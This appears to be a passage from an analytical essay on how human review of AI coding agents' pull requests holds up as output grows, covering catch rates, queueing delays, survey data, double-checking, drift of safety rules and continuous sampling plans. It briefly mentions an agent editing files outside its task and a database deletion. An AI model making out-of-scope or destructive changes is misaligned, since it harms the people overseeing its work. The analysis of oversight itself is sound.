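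Good practice makes a real difference, but a single reviewer in these experiments still missed around half of the faults, even under favourable conditions. Fagan's teams, which used several people, preparation and meetings, did much better on one program. An organisation could inspect its payment system that way, but probably not every change its agents make.

### A realistic catch rate

A reasonable estimate is that one fresh reviewer finds about 10% to 60% of faults. A rate of 45% to 60% is plausible when the change is small and the reviewer has enough time and knows what kind of fault to look for, so the 60% assumed in earlier examples is near the top of the range. When the change is large, or nobody has mentioned the relevant kind of fault, 10% to 20% is more realistic, and some groups did worse.

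The range could understate how many faults colleagues catch when they know the code well and will have to repair it if it breaks, because most of the experiments used unfamiliar code and participants had little at stake. It could also overstate how many faults reviewers catch at work, because the researchers planted faults in nearly everything people reviewed. Serious faults are rarer at work, and people miss more of what they rarely see. An organisation can find out how many faults its own reviewers catch only by planting some in its own pull requests.

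Time may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. In a study by Tufano and colleagues, developers took an average of 42 minutes to review programs of at most a few hundred lines, and typically found half of the planted issues. At that pace, reviewing 50 pull requests a day would take 35 hours, more than four people working full-time.

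## When output outgrows the reviewers

Before an organisation orders people to read everything its agents write, it can calculate whether they have the time. Review capacity is the amount of code that reviewers can read carefully in a day:

capacity = reviewers × hours per day × careful reading speed

Ten people who each review for 2 hours a day at 300 lines an hour can read 6,000 lines a day. If the agents produce 24,000 lines a day, each person has to read 1,200 lines an hour to keep up, more than twice the maximum speed SmartBear recommends. If two people must read each change, as in Amazon's 90-day reset, that rises to 2,400 lines an hour, or 40 a minute.

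The reviewers could instead keep to 300 lines an hour and let the rest wait. The backlog would then grow by 18,000 lines a day and reach 180,000 after ten working days. The team would need another 30 days to clear it, even if the agents stopped work.

Line count is a crude measure of review work, because a reviewer can safely skip through a thousand lines of sample data but may need an hour for ten lines of tax logic. Still, a team with only a quarter of the review time it needs probably can't make up the difference by skipping the easy parts.

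### Delays before the limit

Long delays begin well before output reaches capacity, because changes arrive in bunches and some take much longer to review than others. The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer, with changes arriving at random and review times that vary at random. In this model,

mean time in the system = mean review time / (1 − utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the reviewer's available time that incoming work takes up. At 80% utilisation, the average change spends five times its review time in the system, and at 95% it spends 20 times. If reviews average one hour, that means 5 or 20 hours of reviewing time. For someone who reviews for two hours a day, 20 hours is ten working days. Going from 80% to 95% takes only a 19% increase in output, but it quadruples the delay.

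Delays would be much shorter with ten interchangeable reviewers sharing one queue. The corresponding formula gives an average total time, including waiting, of about 1.2 times the review time at 80% utilisation and 2.7 times at 95%. But reviewers often aren't interchangeable. If only one person understands how the company calculates tax, every change to the tax-calculation code waits for that person, and the one-reviewer model fits better. Above 100% utilisation, the queue grows without limit in both models.

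### What overloaded teams do

An overloaded team can let changes wait, skim them, combine them into bigger reviews or bypass the rule. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found signs of all four when they interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among people who could compare, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began helping to write code, and 22% said it had become easier. The survey also asked about particular problems:

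| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Someone merged the change before the reviewer got to it | 15% | 19% | 14% |

The last row shows no clear change, so skimming reviews seems to have grown more than bypassing them outright. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond. But in a separate survey of 239 people, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that 77.8% saw more pull requests needing review once AI-written ones became common.

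In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of people who used AI for review said it made them faster. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because the busiest people are the most likely to try it. AI reviewers can also create more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer. Contributors responded to the new tool by sending in more changes, and maintainers, the people who look after a project, reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each one.

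### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of what happens to review comes from the company whose technology chief ordered developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
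| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If the average size grew in proportion, each reviewer had about 3.6 times as many lines to review.

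As output grew, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. It seems unlikely that people read twice as many changes as carefully as before and found nothing more to mention, though a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

Delays followed the pattern the queueing model predicts. Before volume took off, nine in ten pull requests that received a human comment were merged within about 63 hours of the first saved change. This rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, waiting times came back down, but mainly because more changes were merged without a human comment.

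In its strictest comparison, the study attributes about a 1.5-fold rise in each developer's output to AI use. It doesn't establish how much of the remaining growth was also due to AI. This makes AI's effect on productivity harder to judge, but reviewers had to handle all the added output whatever its cause.

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence that review had been unnecessary, partly because the number of reverts can grow even when their share doesn't. At a constant share, 3.1 times as many pull requests means 3.1 times as many reverts, and customers are affected by the number of failures rather than the percentage of changes that caused them.

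Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, and people who read less of the code are likely to notice fewer faults or notice them later. Teams often fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold at the usage levels of April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, though the study doesn't show whether the bugs were new or old.

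Other changes at the company could also have masked the effect of weaker review. Suppose the human catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, while better models and automated checks halved the share of changes that reached reviewers with a fault. Reviewers would have missed 40% of faults before and 80% of half as many afterwards, so the same share of changes would be merged with a fault. The company would be relying on its models and tools for safety, but it couldn't tell this from its revert rate.

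### How many agent pull requests people review

Figures for public projects vary widely, even when they come from the same database. The earlier figure, that 84% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, which used a database called AIDev. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also used AIDev, but kept only closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Of those 11,048 pull requests, 1,249 (11%) had no comment from a person. Much of the gap probably comes from counting comments rather than reviews, since a comment can be as brief as "thanks".

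The low figure is also weak evidence that agents' work in particular goes unreviewed. In projects where *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* could compare the two, a person reviewed 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by people, based on its counts. The content of the comments differed more. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on people's work.

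Some evidence suggests that human review becomes more common, not less, as agents spread. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for work written by people. However, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with an equivalent figure of 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' work therefore received more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

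The volume of code seems to matter more than whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For accounts that used automation to merge 300 or more pull requests in a quarter, the rate was below 30%.

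Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines also fell, to 36% of its earlier level on pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% on the others. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying these figures gives a total of 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before. This estimate is rough because it mixes medians with pooled averages, but it is what one would expect if people spread a nearly fixed amount of attention over more code.

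Coverage can therefore rise while scrutiny falls. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer line comments, although the median change was no smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned to give agents only the tasks that agents do well.

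### Adding a second reviewer

Organisations often respond to missed faults by requiring another approval. If each reviewer catches 60% of faults and their misses are independent, adding a second reviewer would raise the share caught from 60% to 84%, because both would miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

But reviewers tend to miss some of the same faults. If m is the share that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses, then

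share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

People may also read less carefully when they know that someone else will read the change too. The table shows what happens if each reviewer's catch rate drops from 60% to 45% for this reason:

| Each reviewer catches | Correlation between misses | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 72% |
| 45% | 0 | 70% |
| 45% | 0.5 | 57% |

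In the last case, two reviewers catch fewer faults than one careful reviewer would alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair does better only if each person still catches at least 48% of the faults. In an already overloaded team, the second reading takes time from other changes, so catch rates could easily fall below that.

These correlations and catch rates are assumptions, but there is some real evidence from hospitals, which often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before giving it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single checks. The second check removed about 29% of the errors, while an independent checker with a 60% catch rate would have removed 60%. In the formula, a correlation of 0.5 reduces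 misses from 40% to 28%, a 30% reduction. The close match is a coincidence, since nobody measured each nurse's catch rate, but it suggests a correlation of that size is realistic.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. According to a summary on a US government patient-safety site, only one high-quality study linked double-checking to fewer errors, and none found a difference in harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that the review mainly demonstrated a lack of good studies. That is a fair objection to concluding that double-checking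 doesn't work.

How well a double-check works may depend most on what the second nurse knows beforehand. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses caring for children in hospital. The nurses almost always followed the double-checking rule but rarely checked independently. Usually the first nurse "primed" the second, for instance by announcing the dose before asking for confirmation. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with single checks. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 medicines. If double-checking achieved the reduction found in the classic comparison, preventing each error would take about 124 hours.

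Reviewers can also check the right thing and still miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double-check could have stopped 29 errors made while ordering or preparing a medicine, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step together and not recognised the mistake. These were simulated emergencies, so the nurses were under far more time pressure than most code reviewers. But nurses on ordinary wards are under pressure too, and *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists high workloads, interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons for skipping checks.

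The second reviewer of a pull request is usually primed too, because the page shows the first reviewer's approval and comments. An organisation could hide these until the second reviewer has finished, or ask one reviewer to look for security flaws and the other to compare the code with the original request. Either change should make the two less likely to miss the same problems without adding review hours, but neither helps if they don't have time to read the code.

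The political scientist Scott Sagan argued more broadly against adding checkers in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the United States rushed to add guards at nuclear sites following the September 11 attacks. He warned that redundancy can backfire in three ways: a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once, people can shirk because they expect others to do the work, and an organisation that feels safer can take more risks.

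Each of these has a counterpart in code review. Two reviewers may both trust a test that repeats the code's mistake, and each may leave the difficult file to the other. Developers may also submit code they haven't checked. One developer told Newman and colleagues that people push out whatever the agent produced and expect "other people to be the checks and balances".

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guarded site and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism could work, but not how often it does. The nuclear security specialist Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that the dangers were real but replied that they show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The same is true of reviewers. An organisation can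 test whether a second reviewer helps by planting errors in changes, giving some changes to one reviewer and others to two, and comparing how many errors get through.

### Buying capacity or slowing the agents

A company controls both its review capacity and its agents' output. It can hire more reviewers, or it can limit its agents to producing what the existing reviewers can read.

In the opening example, reading each day's 24,000 lines at 300 lines an hour takes 80 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $8,000 a day, or $2 million in a working year of 250 days. A bank could afford that, and might consider it cheap compared with losing a customer database. But the cost doubles whenever output doubles, and doubles again if every change needs two readers. New reviewers also need to learn the code before they can judge it, so a company can expand its agents' output much faster than its supply of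 competent reviewers.

Companies can reduce the work of reviewing each change. The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated two approaches as most helpful. One was organisational support for reviewers, such as writing down knowledge that only experienced staff have. The other was making authors do more before they ask for a review, such as running an AI tool on the change and fixing what it finds. The survey collected opinions and did not measure whether either approach increased the number of faults caught.

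Slowing the agents takes less effort. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that when work arrives faster than people can process it, a system keeps running only if it slows the incoming work or drops some of it. His example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent project that had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Many changes in such a queue become too outdated to merge, so the effort of writing them is wasted anyway. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes stops accepting contributions for a while.

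Pi's rule is easy to enforce, but it turns away good changes from strangers and doesn't limit a trusted colleague who runs fifty agents. A company could instead limit how many agent pull requests may be open at once. Over a long period, the average time a change spends in the queue equals the average number in the queue divided by the number completed per day. If reviewers complete 20 a day and the limit is 40, changes wait at most two days on average. When agents reach the limit, they have to stop until a person has dealt with one of the open pull requests.

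Leaving agents idle loses the work they would have produced, but that loss may be smaller than it appears. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Those who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved changes 180% more often, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in several app stores, but total use of new apps didn't increase.

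Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human work further along, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of production in which both count equally, that elasticity gives

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's output and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A grows without limit and H stays the same, output rises by only about 26%. A company whose work resembled this would lose little by making its agents wait for people.

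However, the estimate doesn't separate review from the other human stages. Some teams also release on a fixed schedule, and each release can contain more than it used to. A company with many small, valuable fixes waiting would lose more from a limit than these averages suggest, and delaying an urgent security patch could be worse than reviewing it hurriedly.

Agents' output doesn't have to outgrow review, because managers can throttle it. But that means holding back a tool they bought for speed. The company that ordered its developers to double their output measured success by the number of merged pull requests. Limiting output to what people could carefully review would have made that target almost impossible to reach, and the company bypassed its reviewers instead.

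## What happens to strict safety rules as years pass

The company that ordered its developers to double their output ended up with less code review without abolishing it. Hazardous industries have had strict rules for much longer than software companies have, and researchers there describe three ways the rules weaken. Organisations keep adding rules until nobody can tell which ones help. People keep a rule on paper while doing less of what it requires. People also gradually change their idea of what counts as breaking a rule, and sincerely believe they still comply.

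### Rules that pile up

Drew Rae, a safety researcher in Australia, and his colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018. They defined it, in a paper quoted by RMIT, a university in Melbourne, as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer.

Clutter grows because adding a rule is easier than removing one. According to myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, none of the organisations in the study demanded evidence before adding an activity. But a manager who removes one risks being blamed for the next accident. Lingard reports in *What is safety clutter, really?* that construction firms worry their safety systems are bloated but are reluctant to remove anything. Suppose a software company adds three checks a year, each adding five minutes per change, and removes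 none. After four years every change takes an extra hour, though nobody decided that an hour was reasonable.

In an extreme case described in *What is safety clutter?*, a podcast episode about the paper, people ended up creating a hazard on site for a manager, presumably so that there was something to find. A second check can catch what the first one missed, as a second code reviewer sometimes does, so Rae goes too far in the episode by saying that if two activities perform the same function, at least one is unnecessary. But the claim is a good reason to ask what a second approval adds.

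Rae and his colleague David Provan also distinguish safety work, which is whatever an organisation does to achieve or show safety, from the safety of work, which is how safe the job itself is. The blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* lists their four kinds of safety work: social (affirming that safety matters), demonstrated (proving safety to outsiders), administrative (setting and following rules) and physical (changing the workplace). The post is hostile to the scheme and objects that safety is really about helping people tackle risk. The distinction is still useful for code review, because a company can have an approval on every pull request and a perfect audit record (administrative and demonstrated safety) while its reviewers catch 10% of the faults.

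### Rules that people stop following

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from overload, so together they push it towards accidents. Safety campaigns push it back, but only while someone keeps running them.

People usually can't see the drift, because hazardous systems have several layers of defence. If someone skips one, the others still prevent an accident. Rasmussen therefore expected such defences to decay over time wherever the pressure to cut costs dominates. Code review has the same weakness. Approving a change after reading only its summary usually causes no harm, because most changes are fine and tests catch some of the rest.

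Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Rasmussen also traces the disaster to many earlier decisions. Extra equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had made ships less stable, and the company had moved this one to a port with a different berth and kept its crew short of time. The people who made these decisions worked in separate departments, and each was making a sensible saving.

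This account came from investigations of disasters, which leave out companies that drifted for twenty years without an accident, so it can't show how often drift leads to disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a simulation, which shows that the account is consistent but adds no evidence from real workplaces.

### Departures that come to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something different when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and kept flying. When later flights came back with more damage,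 they raised the amount they would accept. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued that the weather was too cold for the seals, but they couldn't prove it, and managers overruled them.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By her account, people at NASA largely followed its procedures, and each decision to accept some damage became the precedent for the next. Enforcing the existing rules more strictly would therefore have achieved little at NASA, though it might well have saved the ferry.

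Something similar could happen to a team reviewing an agent's work. The agent edits a file outside its task, the reviewer investigates and finds no harm, and after ten such cases nobody mentions stray edits any more. If the team had written down at the start that any stray edit needed an explanation, someone could at least notice how far the team's standard had moved.

### Does caution swing like a pendulum?

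NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) uses the two accidents to develop a theory that organisations swing between safety and other goals such as innovation. It tests the theory on the pharmaceutical firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004.

UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that 48 of the 146 drug firms studied had a serious error, meaning they withdrew a drug for safety reasons, failed to get a new drug approved or had to add a prominent new warning to a label. The researchers used patent applications to measure attention to innovation, and drug testing and articles about new clinical trials to measure attention to safety. After a serious error, patent applications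 fell significantly while testing and trial articles rose. The extra caution faded over time, which UT Austin says can happen because of staff turnover, new leaders, reorganisation, a changing culture, a long period without serious errors or pressure from investors.

The study gives stronger evidence that attention to safety fades than that it swings back and forth like a pendulum. The firms returned to safety because of another error, not on their own. Two-thirds of them had no serious error during the eight years studied, which is a short time to observe a firm going through the cycle twice. The measures also track attention to safety, not safety itself. A firm might run extra trials because the regulator demanded them and stop once it had the answer, which would look like forgetting.

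Caution that jumps after an error and then drains away fits the evidence better. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, simulate it that way. Between errors, attention to safety in their model falls at a rate proportional to what is left, so that

attention after time t = starting attention × e^(−t/T)

where T sets how slowly it fades. If T is two years, 37% remains after two years and 8% after five. The simulation uses no new data, but it does illustrate an awkward problem: firms that take safety seriously have fewer errors, and so fewer reminders.

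Calling the decline "forgetting" also assumes that the firm was right to be so cautious. If engineers have found and fixed the cause of a database deletion, it makes sense to relax the review that followed. Similarly, drug firms that go back to developing new drugs may be helping patients.

### Very safe systems

The French safety researcher René Amalberti argued in 2001 that adding rules eventually stops making a system safer. He was writing about systems such as airlines and railways, where a disaster happens less than about once in ten million operations. The accidents that remain are unusual ones that no rule covers, and a large number of procedures can make people worse at improvising when such an accident begins.

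It also becomes impossible to tell which rules work. An airline with 100,000 flights a year and a one-in-ten-million risk of disaster per flight would expect one disaster a century. If a new rule halved that risk, nobody could detect the change from the airline's own accident record within their career.

Airline travel has become much safer since 2001, so the limit was less firm than Amalberti suggested. Agents are still far from that limit. If 0.1% of their actions were harmful, they would fail 10,000 times as often as the safest systems he described. Managers therefore can't yet use Amalberti's limit to reject new controls on agents, though the argument about clutter may still apply.

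### Outside approval in software

After an outage, companies often add a rule that a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, must approve significant changes. The research programme DORA measured this kind of "heavyweight" approval by combining answers from its survey of software professionals for *State of DevOps 2019* (2019). Respondents in organisations with such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that the process was associated with fewer failed changes. In one sentence of the report, DORA describes the process as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failed changes, but this is probably a slip.

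An earlier survey of more than 9,200 people is often cited for the same point. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014) reported that external approval significantly slowed delivery while doing "almost nothing to improve stability". But Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) measured stability by how quickly teams recovered from failures, not by how many changes failed. No practice in the survey, including automated testing, correlated strongly with the failure rate.

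DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release bigger batches less often, and that bigger batches fail more. The 2019 data supported this, but bigger batches fail more often partly because they contain more changes. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a month and each has a 2% chance of causing a failure. If it releases five changes together each week, about 10% of releases fail. If it releases all 20 at once, 33% fail. The expected number of faulty changes is the same, although engineers will find a faulty change faster among five than among 20.

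The survey also can't show that approval causes poor performance. Slow delivery counts towards being a low performer, so anything that delays releases will tend to be associated with low performance. Poor performance could also lead to approval, since DORA observes that organisations add approvals after problems with releases. Suppose there are 200 teams, half with fragile systems and half with sturdy ones. 60% of the fragile teams and 10% of the sturdy ones are low performers, and outages have led 80 fragile teams but only 20 sturdy ones to adopt outside approval. Half of the teams with approval are then low performers, compared with a fifth of the rest. The ratio is 2.5, close to DORA's figure, even though approval had no effect. A company could get better evidence by introducing approval for some systems before others, in random order, and counting failures in both groups.

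DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends having colleagues review code, supported by automated tests, and warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. Its findings are mainly evidence against rules like the senior sign-off that Amazon denies introducing, rather than against peer review.

### What accidents have changed for good

Coal mining offers some of the best evidence that accidents make organisations safer. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) studied fatal accidents in US mines from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that mines learn from both their own disasters and those of others. BYU, where Madsen worked, reports that the data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal incidents. It also reports that a fatal accident cut the likelihood of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, and of one at any US mine by 2.5%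 to 3%.

The improvement at the mine itself began to fade after two years, and by about the fifth year the mine was as dangerous as before. Minor accidents had an even smaller effect, reducing the risk of a fatal accident by 7% for only one year.

The 85% figure also needs some caution. Madsen says that a given mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years. At that rate, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would be followed by another at the same mine within two years, so the estimate could depend on about half a dozen accidents that didn't happen. Large mines have more accidents than average, which would raise both numbers.

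Madsen couldn't establish why the effect faded, but he pointed to staff turnover of 37% a year. If people left at random, 40% of those who remembered an accident would still be there after two years and 10% after five, which matches the timing of the fade quite well. Knowledge gained from failures may still decay more slowly than knowledge gained from successes, as it did in a study of orbital launches that Liu and Triantis cite.

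Some measures have lasted for decades. After an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968, Congress required federal inspectors to visit every underground coal mine at least four times a year, and they still do. That schedule was in force throughout Madsen's study, so the inspections had probably helped to lower the level of risk that mines returned to when they went "back to normal".

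In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration then required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are dangerously close to the ground. Airliners still carry improved versions, which sound whether or not the pilots remember why they are there. In 1981 the agency also banned non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, because chatter had distracted crews before earlier crashes. That rule is still in force too, but when a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, investigators found that the pilots had broken it.

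Ferries got a similar fix after Zeebrugge, when international rules began to require indicators on the bridge that show whether the doors are closed. The captain no longer has to assume they are closed because the crew hasn't reported a problem.

These measures changed the equipment, gave the job of checking to someone outside the company, or both. The inspector doesn't share the mine's production targets, and regular visits can reveal drift before it kills anyone. However, these are a few measures that lasted, and a fair test would also count the devices and inspection regimes that organisations dropped. Safer equipment can also help less than expected, because, as Rasmussen warned, people adapt to a wider safety margin by using it up, as drivers may do with anti-lock brakes. He wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and preferred to make the limits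 of safe operation visible.

### Mines, ferries and software teams

In Rasmussen's model, drifting across the safety boundary causes an accident if the crossing can't be reversed. Software teams can reverse most of their crossings. A team that merges 50 changes a day, with 2% failing, has one failure a day to learn from, while an average mine has one every 250 years. The software team can therefore find out within weeks whether a rule reduces ordinary failures, and drop it if it doesn't. Letting review lapse on changes that are easy to undo may be a reasonable way to save effort.

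The comparison with mining is much closer for mistakes that a team can't undo, such as leaking customer data or deleting a database along with its backups. These are rare enough for people to forget the last one, and the many small failures in between are little help in judging how well the defences against the serious ones still work. Drift may even be faster because most other mistakes are easy to undo, since a reviewer who skims a hundred changes without consequences can carry the habit over to one that can't be undone.

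Most software teams also lack an outside inspector. The nearest equivalent is a setting that blocks unapproved changes, but the company's own administrators can usually switch it off on a busy day. Replit's separation of development and production databases is more like the ferry's indicator lights, because it keeps working after everyone who remembers the deletion has left.

Agents are too new for anyone to have tracked a review rule for five years after an incident, so how long such rules last in software is a guess. Memory of an accident faded at mining companies as miners left. A software company may also replace the agent within months, and the rule written for the old agent could then become unnecessary while reviewers still remember the incident clearly.

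## Reviewing a sample, with rules for tightening and relaxing

Strict review after an incident tends to fade, so an organisation may do better to decide in advance when and how to relax it. It can do this with a switching rule, which tightens or relaxes review according to recent results. Statisticians have designed such rules for factories since the 1940s, and one of the earliest would suit a team that has just been told to check everything.

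### Dodge's plan

Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published his continuous sampling plan in 1943. He designed it for goods that leave a production line one at a time, and agents' pull requests arrive in much the same way. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the procedure. For a software team, it would work like this:

1. Check every pull request until i in a row have passed.
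2. After that, check only a fraction f of them, chosen at random.
3. When a check finds a fault, go back to checking every one.

Dodge's plan starts with the same exhaustive review that companies order after an incident. Under the plan, this review ends once the results are good enough and restarts automatically after a fault.

In the long run, the share of items that people check is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

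Here p is the probability that an item is faulty, so (1 − p)^i is the probability that i items in a row are sound. If faults are very rare, this probability is close to 1 and F is close to f. If faults are common, the team almost never sees i sound items in a row, so it keeps checking every item and F is close to 1.

Suppose i = 50, f = 0.1 and p = 0.02. The probability of 50 sound items in a row is about 36%, so

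F = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.364) ≈ 23%

Following the team through one cycle gives the same answer. Full checking lasts about 87 items on average, more than 50 because each fault restarts the count. Sampling then lasts about 500 items, because one item in 50 is faulty and the team checks one in ten. The team checks all of the first 87 items and 50 of the next 500, which is 137 of every 587.

The table shows how the plan responds to better or worse agents, if reviewers never miss a fault and the team corrects every fault they find:

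| Share of items that are faulty | Share of items checked | Faulty items that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 2% | 23% | 15 |
| 4% | 46% | 22 |
| 10% | 96% | 4 |

The number of faults that get through review peaks at about 22 per 1,000 items, when roughly 4% of items are faulty. If the agents get any worse, the team spends so much time checking every item that fewer faults get through. Dodge called this peak the average outgoing quality limit. A factory can use it to promise a certain quality without knowing what share of its items are faulty.

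These are long-run averages. In simulations, Mayureesawan found that the formulas were very good approximations for runs of at least 2,000 items, which is 40 working days at 50 pull requests a day. Over a shorter period, a team will probably check more than F, because the plan begins with full checking.

The workload also swings widely around the average. Checking all 50 pull requests takes about 35 hours a day at the pace estimated earlier, while checking one in ten takes three and a half. A team staffed for the quiet periods would fall behind as soon as it found a fault and had to return to full review. Hryniewicz considers this sudden switch the plan's weakest point, because frequent changes in inspection intensity are hard to organise.

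In 1951, Dodge and a colleague proposed a milder version that returns to full checking only if a second fault turns up soon after the first. This version reacts more slowly when quality suddenly drops, so they also proposed checking the next four items after any fault. Other statisticians added more levels of sampling, so that the share of items checked falls gradually as a good record grows longer.

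### When reviewers miss faults

So far, the reviewers have been perfect. If they catch only a share c of the faults in the items they check, each check finds a fault with probability p × c, and the formula becomes

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − pc)^i)

With a catch rate of 80%, F is about 20%. Reviewers stop 80% of the faults in the 20% of items they review, or about 16% of all faults.

The share checked has fallen from 23% to 20% because the reviewers got worse, when a manager would want it to rise. A missed fault counts as a pass, so careless reviewers get out of full checking sooner. Reviewers who catch 30% of faults have a 74% chance of passing the first 50 items without finding one, compared with 36% for reviewers who catch every fault. *Minimum average fraction inspected for continuous sampling plan CSP-1 under inspection error* (Wang and Chen, 1997) gives formulas for choosing i when inspectors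 make mistakes, but a team would first need to know its reviewers' error rate.

False alarms, by contrast, lead to more checking. If the same reviewers also reject 5% of sound items, and every rejection restarts the count, the team ends up checking about 76% of items. Someone should therefore confirm that a fault is real before the team returns to full checking.

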